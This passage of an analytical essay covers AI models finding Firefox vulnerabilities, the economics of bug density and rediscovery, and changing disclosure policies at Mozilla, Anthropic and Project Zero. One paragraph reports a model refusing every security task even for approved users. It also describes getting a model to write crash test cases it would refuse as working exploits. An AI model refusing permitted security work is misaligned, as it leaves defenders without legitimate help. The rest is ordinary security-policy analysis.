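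Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to what Mozilla did. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set tasks on real software and hardware without planting any bugs. Some tasks required the model to find a new vulnerability, while others allowed it to exploit a known one. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, solved 63% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks.

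Other companies' models caught up with Mythos Preview quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute found that an early version of GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level, according to *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, as CyberMaterial reported, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* puts it ahead of Anthropic's next version too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published the same month, reported that the company's models had found critical vulnerabilities in major browsers. So a team doesn't need Mythos in particular, but OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners.

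Open-weight models are further behind. The Institute (AISI) found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier and is also older than the model that gave Mozilla its first good results. AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A newer open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built the attacks on Firefox that Ament and colleagues described, but it started from published fixes, so it did not have to find the bugs itself.

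A capable model may also refuse to help. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's own test of attacks against server software, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, even in a version for approved security users. Mozilla's method requires less than a working attack, only a test case that triggers an error. One Hacker News user had found that Opus 4.6 readily wrote such test cases, though it would probably refuse to produce a working break-in. Projects planning to copy Mozilla should check whether a model will write these test cases before they build a harness around it.

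### An experiment that would settle it

Mozilla could still run the missing comparison, starting with Firefox 147, the last version before the fixes from Anthropic's search. Mozilla has since fixed hundreds of bugs that were already in that version, so it could score each search against those known bugs.

The experiment needs at least four searches. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would each run in an ordinary coding agent with a simple prompt, and again in Mozilla's pipeline. A fuzzing run would provide the comparison with existing tools that flyingpenguin asked for, and a search with a small open-weight model would test Fort's claim. Every search, including the fuzzing run, would cover the same randomly chosen files and have the same budget. Mozilla would repeat each one several times, because a model's results vary from run to run.

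Engineers would rate the findings without knowing which search produced them. Mozilla would then publish the number of distinct bugs at each severity, the overlap between searches, the number of reports it rejected and the hours its staff spent. Models trained after the fixes came out would need a separate test on current code, since their training data might include those fixes.

Suppose the four main searches gave these invented results:

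| | Ordinary coding agent | Mozilla's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 10 bugs | 60 bugs |
| Mythos Preview | 40 bugs | 240 bugs |

With either model, the pipeline finds six times as many bugs as an ordinary agent. Mythos finds four times as many as Opus, whichever tooling is used. Replacing Mythos with Opus would lose 180 of the 240 bugs, and replacing the pipeline with an ordinary agent would lose 200. These losses add up to more than 240, so nobody could say what share of the bugs came from the model and what share from the tooling.

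The existing evidence fits this pattern better than it fits either side's account. Mozilla couldn't use models at scale when the models only read code, and Mythos then found several times as many bugs as other models in the same pipeline. But how much each factor contributed matters to a small project deciding what to do. If Mythos could find nearly 240 bugs when run in an ordinary coding agent, the project could skip most of the engineering and apply for access to a stronger model. If Opus could come close to 240 in the pipeline with ten times as many attempts, the project would do better to build a harness now.

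## Whether the supply of bugs will run out

With a good model and good tooling, Mozilla can find bugs by the hundred, but that makes little difference if Firefox contains tens of thousands of them. Holley claims the bugs are finite, but a finite supply helps defenders only if they can remove bugs faster than developers add new ones, and before attackers find them. Security researchers had argued for two decades before Mythos about whether this is possible.

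### Sparse or dense

In 2014 Americans were debating whether their government should report the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them for spying. *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014) argued that the answer depended on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, fixing one removes a vulnerability that an attacker already has or would probably have found. If they are dense, two countries searching the same program will mostly find different ones, so fixing those that one country finds hardly slows the other.

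Dan Geer (2014) made the same point in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*. Geer was a security researcher at In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves US intelligence agencies. He wrote that removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand "has no detectable value". By the same reasoning, Mozilla's 271 fixes would have made Firefox much safer if it had contained 500 vulnerabilities, but hardly any safer if it had contained 50,000.

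Geer believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market. The government would offer ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought, which would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. But colleagues were seeing web applications so large that only machines could have written them, and he couldn't say how machine-made vulnerabilities would change his analysis.

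Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so fixing the easy ones would help even if many hard ones remained. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that nobody reported for two years, until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) gave a third answer, that people can clean up particular programs, such as Chrome, by searching them very hard, but the world has an enormous amount of other code, and it changes quickly. This fits the events of 2026 fairly well. Mozilla can concentrate on one program, but the maintainers of thousands of others can't all get the same attention.

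*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. That may well be true of Firefox, but Holley is still close enough to being right if the remaining bugs are so hard to find that no attacker can afford to look for them.

### Rescorla's case against looking

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented in 2004 and published in 2005, Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding vulnerabilities did any measurable good. He worried that a published fix also tells attackers about the bug, and many users install fixes late or never. If the finder keeps quiet, attackers can exploit the bug only if they find it themselves.

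He divided the damage into public and private. Public damage comes after the fix is out, when any attacker can learn about the bug. Private damage comes earlier, if a small group of attackers finds the bug first and uses it in secret.

| | No attacker finds the bug | An attacker finds the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Finder reports it | Public damage | Public damage |
| Finder keeps quiet | None | Private damage + public damage |

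If *p* is the chance that an attacker will find the bug, reporting it is better only when *p* × (private damage + public damage) is greater than the public damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public damage would be $100,000 and the private damage $25,000. Reporting is worthwhile only if *p* is above 80%. If automatic updates cut the public damage to $10,000, the threshold drops to 29%. This makes the case for fixing bugs in Firefox much stronger than the case for publishing flaws in factory controllers that nobody can update. AI that turns fixes into exploits within hours raises the threshold again because it increases the public damage.

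Rescorla had no direct measurement of *p*, so he looked at whether discoveries slow down as software ages. If they don't, the pool of bugs must be so large that any particular one is unlikely to be found twice. He examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear slowdown in any of them. He also grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline in discoveries.

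He had deliberately chosen assumptions that favoured bug hunting, which makes the result more striking. But he concluded only that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and did not show that the rate was constant.

Critics challenged *p*. On a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that long experience suggested people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question and that nobody had studied it enough. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment (2005) used Microsoft's patch announcements to argue that independent rediscovery was too common to dismiss. He also objected that Rescorla's database often had the wrong dates for when a bug entered the code and when somebody found it.

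### Old code that got safer

Ozment fixed the dating problem by going through the source history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these older bugs fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

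A statistical model fitted to the dates suggested that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. So the supply was running down, but slowly. Even with unusually careful maintainers, it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original vulnerabilities.

Geer later cited the study as evidence that "stable code bases under stable oversight can cleanse themselves" of vulnerabilities. Firefox's code base is not stable, so that conclusion may not apply to it. The estimate also covers only bugs that people could find with the methods of the time. Two decades later, one of the bugs Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview was in OpenBSD.

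In a similar study of Firefox, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues dated 1,630 vulnerabilities in versions released between 2011 and 2020 by tracing the lines each fix changed back to the release that introduced them. Half the vulnerabilities lasted less than 308 days, and 90% lasted less than 4.2 years. The density of remaining vulnerabilities generally fell over the period, but new code was not reliably safer than old code.

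The decline was probably real and looks like good news for Holley, but it was a decline in the bugs that fuzzers and people were able to find. Remaining vulnerabilities could be counted only if somebody found them later. Shi and colleagues warned that recent versions therefore look cleaner than they are, because people haven't finished finding their bugs. A bug that everybody had missed could not appear in the data. Mozilla's May post included bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, which were in Firefox throughout the study.

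The number of fixes also depends heavily on how hard people look for bugs. OpenSSL got much more attention after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, its monthly code changes had tripled and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). OpenSSL had not become worse, and the paper concludes that a low count may only mean that people aren't searching. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) looked at 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

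The number of bugs fixed, whether high or low, doesn't show how many remain. Mozilla fixed only about 20 a month in 2025, but Firefox still had many more, as became clear the following April.

### When two people find the same bug

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery directly and got different results. RAND, a research organisation, estimated that other people find only 5.7% of zero-days within a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma*. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15 to 20%.

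The gap grows over time. If the yearly rate stays constant, others will find about a quarter of an attacker's secret bugs within five years by RAND's figure, and 56 to 67% of them if the rate is 15 to 20%.

Both estimates could be right about their own samples. RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits, which skilled people had chosen to develop and keep secret. Herr and his colleagues studied reported bugs in browsers, Android and other software, where many researchers search the same code and several find the same easier bugs. RAND's low figure also fits its conclusion, discussed in *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017), that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

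Both studies predate the use of language models to find bugs. The rate should be higher when everybody searches with similar models, and there are signs that it is. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. A commenter on Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying that its Codex Security tool independently found flaws matching four of the six vulnerabilities later fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a small network program. That share is much higher than in either study, but it comes from one program with six bugs, and OpenAI had reason to pick a good example.

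The old argument about density would change if attackers and defenders found more of the same bugs, because fixing bugs could then do some good even in a program full of them. Suppose a program has 10,000 bugs, and an attacker and a defender each find 100 of them at random. On average they will have one bug in common, so the defender's fixes barely affect the attacker. Now suppose the program still has 10,000 bugs, but both use the same model, which can find only 200 of them. If each again finds 100, they will have about 50 in common, and the defender's fixes will remove about half of the attacker's bugs.

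This is stronger support for Holley's case than his claim that the bugs are finite. Mozilla doesn't have to find every bug in Firefox if it is the first to find the ones that attackers' tools can find.

But attackers with the same model find the same bugs at about the same time, so a defender can't leave a confirmed bug unfixed for months and hope nobody else notices. The overlap also lasts only while the models are similar, and an attacker with a better one could start finding the other 9,800. Defenders have already seen something like this. Mythos Preview found hundreds of bugs after Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox, and in November GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 more, though some of those may have been in newer code.

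### Estimating how many are left

Researchers can also use rediscovery to estimate how many bugs nobody has found. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015) drew attention to techniques Geer has proposed for estimating the number of vulnerabilities in software.

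Suppose one search finds *a* bugs, a second finds *b*, and *m* bugs are found by both. If the searches are independent, the second should find about the same share of the first search's bugs as of all bugs. So *m* / *a* is about *b* / total, and the total is about *a* × *b* / *m*.

For example, if one search finds 200 bugs, a second finds 150, and 30 are in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000. Together the searches would have found 320 different bugs, so about 680 would remain. If 120 had been in both, the estimated total would be 250, and about 20 would remain. A large overlap therefore suggests that the supply is nearly exhausted.

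That inference fails if there are bugs that neither search can find. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, and a certain kind of model can find 300 of them but never the other 700. Two searches with such models each find 60% of the 300, or 180 bugs. If each search finds its 180 at random, they will have 108 in common. The formula then gives 180 × 180 / 108 = 300, which is the number of bugs this kind of model can find and excludes the other 700.

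The opposite mistake happens when the searches suit different bugs, as a fuzzer and a language model might.

| Two searches of a program with 1,000 bugs (invented) | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Same blind spots | 180 | 180 | 108 | 300 |
| Different strengths | 175 | 175 | 15 | about 2,000 |

Language models probably belong in the second row. They learn from much of the same public code and many of the same published vulnerabilities, and harnesses like Mozilla's reward the same kind of result, a crash with a memory error. Models from two companies would be somewhat more independent than two runs of the same model, but nobody knows by how much. Even if two models found nearly the same bugs in Firefox, many others could remain.

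The calculation also requires both searches to cover the same version of the code. If Mozilla fixes the first batch before the second search begins, the overlap will be zero even if few bugs remain. Somebody also has to record the duplicates. Mozilla's pipeline already checks for duplicates so it can discard them, so Mozilla may have much of the data it would need. It has not published such an estimate.

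A more useful measure for Mozilla would be the share of bugs used by attackers that its own search had already found. Mozilla could check this whenever contestants break into Firefox at Pwn2Own or investigators recover an exploit that somebody has used. A rise towards 100% would mean more to users than any estimate of the total number of bugs.

### Firefox fixes since April

In May, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's old bugs, though they were happy with their progress. Their monthly chart ends in April, and later figures are scattered across security notices and press reports.

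Firefox fixes are hardest to track in the summer and early autumn, because press totals often combine them with Chrome's. Arghire reported dozens of fixes across the two browsers on 2 September (*Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and over 100 four weeks later (*Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Firefox has separate figures for October. Version 158 fixed 77 flaws on 13 October (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026), and version 159 had 167 patches two weeks later, by Arghire's count. A small update on 17 November fixed two flaws, both rated high and both found by Mozilla (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1*, 2026).

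These numbers are hard to compare with April's because Mozilla changed how it counts. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) begins with a note that Mozilla no longer puts all the memory-safety bugs it finds internally under a single CVE. Each bug now gets its own entry.

The 167 patches in Firefox 159 are not directly comparable with earlier counts. They are separate bugs, whereas the 41 entries first listed for Firefox 150 included rollups of several bugs, so comparing the two makes the number of bugs appear to have quadrupled. Comparing the 167 patches with April's 423 fixes makes the number appear to have fallen by more than half, but the April total covers a whole month of releases, and major releases now come twice as often.

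The notice for Firefox 150 now has 43 entries, three of which are rollups containing 316 bugs, so listing every bug separately would give about 356. Firefox 158 and 159, which together cover the four weeks that one release used to cover, had 244 fixes in total. By this rough comparison, the number of fixes had fallen by about a third since April.

But a backlog had inflated April's number, and October's two main releases alone exceeded the February-to-April average of about 187 a month. The conversion also assumes that the new rule treats every kind of bug the way April's count did, which the note doesn't establish, and that press totals match the notices. So these figures don't show whether the number of fixes is falling, only that Firefox still had plenty of bugs to fix half a year after Mozilla's announcement.

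At least six of the entries rated high in the Firefox 158 notice credit Amy Burnett of OpenAI. Five of those bugs are in the code that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for fast programs on web pages. Anthropic had begun its own search with the JavaScript engine at the start of the year. Either these bugs were introduced after the earlier searches, or two companies' models and Mozilla's pipeline had missed them. The same notice lists at least four sandbox escapes that Mozilla found itself, although its pipeline had looked for sandbox escapes first.

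### New code and the age of the bugs

Scanning old files reduces the number of bugs already in Firefox, but it doesn't stop developers from adding more. In May, Mozilla mostly scanned existing files. Its engineers planned to add the models to their continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests each change, so that a model would examine every change as it entered the code. They expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files.

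There are good reasons to expect that. A change is small, it usually comes with an explanation of its purpose, and its author still remembers how it works. If the scan catches a bug before release, most users never have it, so there is no patch gap for an attacker to exploit. Attackers can read the new code too, but a bug in an unreleased version is of little use against people running the released one.

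In the earlier invented example, developers add 10 bugs a month and a monthly search removes half of those present, leaving 10 after each search. If scanning catches eight of the 10 new bugs before they ship, the number left after each search settles at two, even though the search still removes only half.

Scanning code changes won't find every bug. A change can be harmless in itself and still break an assumption that some distant part of the browser relies on. Scanning changes also misses bugs in code that nobody edits, which may be a large share of an old program. In the OpenBSD study, at least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed in seven and a half years. Mozilla therefore needs to scan existing code as well as changes. It doesn't seem to have published how many bugs its scans of changes have caught.

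The best evidence on whether Firefox's old bugs are running out would be the age of the bugs Mozilla finds now. If most of October's bugs were only a few months old, rather than years old, that would suggest old bugs were getting scarce, at least for current models, and that Mozilla was mainly finding bugs its own developers had recently introduced.

No such figures seem to exist for the bugs found since May. The dates of the fixes can't replace them, because some bugs are fixed long after they are reported. Mozilla numbers its bug reports in order, and the Firefox 158 notice includes numbers from 2037979 to 2074171. A bug fixed five weeks later has the number 2088644. If reports came in at a steady pace, some of the bugs fixed in Firefox 158 had been reported roughly three months earlier or more.

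Outsiders could work out the bugs' ages themselves, because Firefox's history is public and Mozilla now lists each bug it finds internally. They could use the method of Shi and colleagues, who traced each fix back to the release that introduced the bug. The method is imprecise because a fix often changes lines of different ages. For 56% of the Firefox vulnerabilities in that study, the earliest and latest plausible dates differed. The method should still be good enough to distinguish a bug introduced this summer from one that is 15 years old.

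## How disclosure practice is changing

Someone who finds a vulnerability in another organisation's software must decide whom to tell and when. If they publish at once, users are warned and may be able to switch the software off or block access to it, but attackers also learn about the flaw before a fix exists. Telling only the maintainer avoids that, but a maintainer under no pressure may take years to fix the flaw or never fix it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after it is fixed or a deadline passes. The period of secrecy is called an embargo.

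The customary deadline is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, followed a "90 + 30" rule from 2021 until this November, according to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). A vendor had 90 days to ship a fix, and Project Zero then waited another 30 for users to install it. The security firm Trail of Bits modelled its rule on this one, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. If a vendor ships a fix on day 40, the firm publishes on day 70.

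Keeping a bug secret for 90 days makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. The two 2017 studies of rediscovery estimated the chance of that at between 5.7% and 20% a year, or between 1% and 5% over 90 days. As an invented example, if AI models became so good that somebody else found half of all reported bugs within 30 days, then at that rate 87.5% would be found within 90 days. Some of the finders would be attackers, so the embargo would hide the bugs more from users than from attackers.

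### Hiding reports after the fix

Mozilla usually hides bug reports for months after a fix, but on 7 May it made twelve public. Firefox 150 had been out for little more than two weeks, and critics had spent that time asking what the 271 bugs were. Mozilla hoped the depth and variety of the reports would make its view of the model more credible and persuade other projects to start searching their own code.

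Mozilla still kept a lot of information private. In the Hacker News thread started by HieronymusBosch, the Mozilla engineer IainIreland linked to one public fix and said the clever part was the test case, which Mozilla had not released. A user called reisse asked why Mozilla withheld it, since Opus could probably work it out from the fix. IainIreland answered that a good researcher could always have done the same, and that secrecy only has to last until Mozilla has shipped the fix to every affected version and given people some time to update. He acknowledged that language models might change that reasoning, and his colleague mccr8 thought Mozilla might need to rethink how long it hides bugs.

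In Anthropic's test on 18 Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview triggered most of the bugs without seeing the hidden reports. For those bugs, secrecy would have delayed an attacker with a similar model by only hours. But Opus 4.5 triggered only two, so hiding the reports still makes the work harder for attackers with weaker models. Mozilla seems to agree, because in November Braun and Kerschbaumer were still describing the same grace period, which lasts until most users have updated.

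Project Zero, by contrast, no longer waits 30 days after a fix to publish a bug's details. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so the delay gave users "a false sense of secrecy".

### One advisory for each bug

By October Mozilla had replaced the rollups that caused so much confusion in April with a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds itself. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla was anticipating a "potential change" to the rules for assigning CVEs. In early November the change was still a proposal under discussion on the CVE Program's GitHub pages. Judging by how Mozilla prepared for it, the change would probably stop vendors from grouping separate bugs under one identifier.

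Vendors have had a lot of freedom in deciding which bugs get a CVE. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describes a voluntary programme for *publicly disclosed* vulnerabilities. A company that finds a bug in its own product and fixes it quietly has not publicly disclosed it. PortSwigger, a web security company, reported that VMware found a serious flaw in its vCenter software in 2017, fixed it and issued no CVE because its own staff had found it. The security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh called this irresponsible. Customers still running an old version had no CVE to warn them.

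These choices can greatly change a release's total. Firefox 150 has 43 entries with some bugs grouped into rollups. It would have about 356 if Mozilla had listed every bug separately, and 40 or fewer if Mozilla, like some browser makers, gave no CVEs to bugs its own staff found. A vendor that switched from leaving out its staff's findings to listing every bug separately would seem about nine times less secure, even if its software had not changed. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

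Separate advisories let outsiders see how many bugs a release fixed and look each one up. They probably also make more work for companies whose patching rules require staff to assess every CVE. Such a company may now have to process hundreds of entries for one browser update that fixes them all.

### Stricter bounties

Mozilla changed its bounty rules on 13 March, more than three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), a post on the Firefox security team's blog, Attack & Defense, lists the changes. To earn a reward, a researcher must now supply a simple test case that reproduces the bug, for example in a build with AddressSanitizer. Reports without credible evidence get a much lower priority.

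Mozilla also now reserves seven days, longer than before, for its own automated tools to find a bug, presumably counting from when the faulty code enters Firefox. If a developer added a bug on Monday that Mozilla's fuzzers would find by Thursday, a researcher running the same open-source fuzzer on more computers might report it on Tuesday, and Mozilla would be paying to learn of it two days early. Mozilla said that duplicate reports had been increasing and that some researchers had been beating its tools in this way, and it wanted to pay for original research instead.

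A third change reserves the top reward for attacks that take over the privileged parent process. A bug that lets an attacker read the parent's memory, or move from one sandboxed process to another, no longer counts as a sandbox escape. The change has more to do with Firefox's design than with AI, because Mozilla is moving risky work such as graphics into separate sandboxed processes.

Other programmes have tightened their terms too. curl stopped paying for reports. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept for its own bounty and reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. In May the SpiderMonkey developer sfink said Mozilla's bounty had so far not been "severely nerfed like Google's", but did not describe what Google had changed.

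Requiring a test case is a good way to filter out invented bugs. It does less to reduce the number of reports of real bugs, because a model can now write the test case after a prompt or two, as Stenberg found at curl. Cutting rewards doesn't necessarily reduce the number either. In May, after it had stopped paying for reports, curl was getting more than one a day.

The main argument against stricter terms is that bounties also compete with the black market. sfink pointed out that anyone holding many AI-found Firefox exploits has a good reason to report them properly, because the exploits are valuable but lose value every day. Lower or less certain rewards weaken that reason. Mozilla admitted that its seven-day rule might affect more reports than the old rule did, but it does not seem to have published how many rewards it has refused.

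### Anthropic's rules for thousands of reports

Coordinated disclosure developed around researchers who reported a few bugs at a time. Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 by November. Its policy for bulk reporting, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, commits the company to labelling AI-found bugs as such, including a candidate patch where it can, and agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends one project a large batch. A human researcher usually confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it.

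On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The new deadlines apply to bugs it reports from 1 January 2027, and the old deadlines still apply to earlier reports.

| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline, all other bugs | 90 days | 45 days |
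| Extension if the maintainer is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Silence before Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the bug | 7 days | 7 days |

Suppose a maintainer fixes a serious bug 20 days after Anthropic reports it in January. Anthropic would normally publish full details on day 50. Without a fix, it would publish on day 30, or on day 44 with an extension. The deadline therefore puts pressure on the maintainer, as intended, because fixing the bug gives users more time before the details are public.

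Garrity, who criticized the ledger, also found the old version of the policy contradictory. Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but it also generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". These statements are compatible if the first refers to a brief notice and the second to the complete report, but the policy doesn't define the difference. The new version keeps both statements and shortens the time periods.

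Severity now affects the deadline as well. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a bug's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. A maintainer who rates a bug moderate instead of high gets 15 more days. Claude rated far more findings high or critical than maintainers did, so these disagreements will be common. The extra time also gives maintainers a reason to choose the lower rating in doubtful cases.

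### What the ledger can prove

Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. At first, each entry shows only a date and a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the full description of the bug. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but changing one word of the description would produce a different hash. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainer about the bug, and names the project only when the disclosure window closes. For findings that stay published, it also releases the description, so anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

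Publishing a hash lets Anthropic show that it did not later rewrite a finding, but it doesn't show that the bug is real. The hash also can't prove the date beside it, because Anthropic takes that date from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared on the page. To check the date, an outsider would need a copy of the page saved at the time.

The ledger doesn't warn users either, because they can't tell which software an entry refers to. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product and the date of each report soon after sending it. This tells users and attackers that the product has an unfixed flaw, without giving the technical details.

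Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own disclosure deadlines. In June Garrity counted ten findings that had gone unpublished for more than 90 days, and another 168 that would pass that mark within a month. In November the company acknowledged that it was still holding back serious reports past the deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. An unenforced deadline puts little pressure on maintainers, but enforcing this one strictly would have meant publishing many unfixed bugs in projects whose maintainers were already overwhelmed.

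The new deadlines also leave out AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS-Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to such findings. The gap could be large because Anthropic has sent nearly two thirds of its reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' review, and an unknown share of those had no human review.

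In May, Anthropic had already relaxed a separate rule that required Glasswing partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that partners could now share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

### The argument on oss-security

Some maintainers doubt that embargoes on AI-found bugs are worth keeping. Much of their debate took place on oss-security, a public mailing list where open-source developers discuss vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) opened the debate on 28 April. Jeremy Stanley helps coordinate security reports for OpenStack, which many organisations use to run their own cloud services. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that anything one person found with a language model was trivial for others to find, and to stop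 handling such reports in secret.

The next day Stanley gave three reasons. His team was trying to manage so many private reports that it was breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. If a report was public from the start, the whole community could help fix it, instead of a few exhausted coordinators.

He also passed on three arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. Some AI companies promise business customers by contract that the model won't learn from their data. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than OpenStack's 90-day maximum for embargoes. And searching with a model is slow and expensive, so somebody else could find the same bug only in the sense that anyone can find any bug with enough time and money.

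The first two address only the worry about leaks through AI services. Dahlman (2026) supported the second by noting that bugs shared with the related private lists can stay secret for at most 14 days, an even shorter period. The third is about rediscovery, and it gets weaker whenever searches get cheaper.

The kernel developer Tarreau (2026) quoted Jacob Bachmeyer's advice to treat bugs found by language models as "already publicly known", and said he was increasingly doing so. In May, Coopersmith (2026) added that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers seemed inclined to do the same.

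The sharpest objection came from ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported a serious flaw to OpenStack, which then made the report public. When ROI AI called such publication careless, Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that the discussion had begun with a maintainer's suspicion that others could find such bugs too. ROI AI answered on 24 May that it had sent OpenStack about a dozen bugs and that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. It thought people were exaggerating how often others find the same bug. It called the publication of its report negligent and said it would not have reported the bug if it had known the report would be made public.

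If ROI AI's account is right, a dozen reports without a duplicate is some evidence against publishing everything immediately, though it is a small sample from one project. The kernel's experience of several people reporting the same bug on the same day is evidence for it. The rate of duplicate reports probably differs a great deal between projects, and maintainers can measure it. A second independent report of a bug is a good reason to end its embargo early, and a project that rarely gets one has less reason to give up secrecy. ROI AI's threat also matters, because if researchers stop reporting bugs to a project that publishes their finds, the project loses its warning and the bugs stay in the code.

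Stanley settled on a milder approach. He would keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful about using public AI services during one. Wheeler proposed moving the many AI-found reports to a separate list so that people could still hold a conversation on the existing one. Stanley also quotes Lucas Holt, who asked that anyone who goes public at least use their AI to include a possible patch.

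### Shorter deadlines, and who needs longer ones

Project Zero announced its own change on 13 November, three days before Anthropic. Under the new rule, called "Full X", it publishes a bug a fixed number of days after reporting it, regardless of whether or when the vendor fixes it. The period is 90 days for now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The first step gives vendors that fix bugs quickly a little more time before publication. If a vendor fixed a bug on day 47, the details used to be published on day 77, but now they stay private until day 90. A vendor that takes the full 90 days no longer gets the extra month. Each day sooner that a vendor releases a fix now gives its users one more day to update before the details are published.

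Like Anthropic, Silvanovich cites the growing chance that somebody else will find the same bug, and adds that attackers can now find and exploit bugs faster. The change also saves work now that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, its staff often had to negotiate with a vendor over whether a bug was fixed. A set date needs no such negotiation, and both sides can automate it.

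Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut could hurt users, because Project Zero would publish bugs before vendors could fix them. Some vendors might decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. The gradual schedule is a reasonable answer to both worries, but not to a third, that vendors would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones. Suppose a company can fix 20 bugs a month and has 20 dangerous ones waiting when Project Zero reports five less serious ones with a 30-day deadline. If it meets the deadline, five of the dangerous bugs wait another month. This problem will remain in 2028 unless vendors have become fast enough to fix everything in a month, which Project Zero hopes to encourage.

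Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious bugs, but Project Zero does not. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a bug can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is right about discovery, though attackers will presumably look harder for the bugs that do the most harm. Under Project Zero's simpler rule, vendors also can't get more time by rating a bug lower. The rule works for Project Zero because the team reports only substantial bugs, whereas Anthropic's findings include minor ones.

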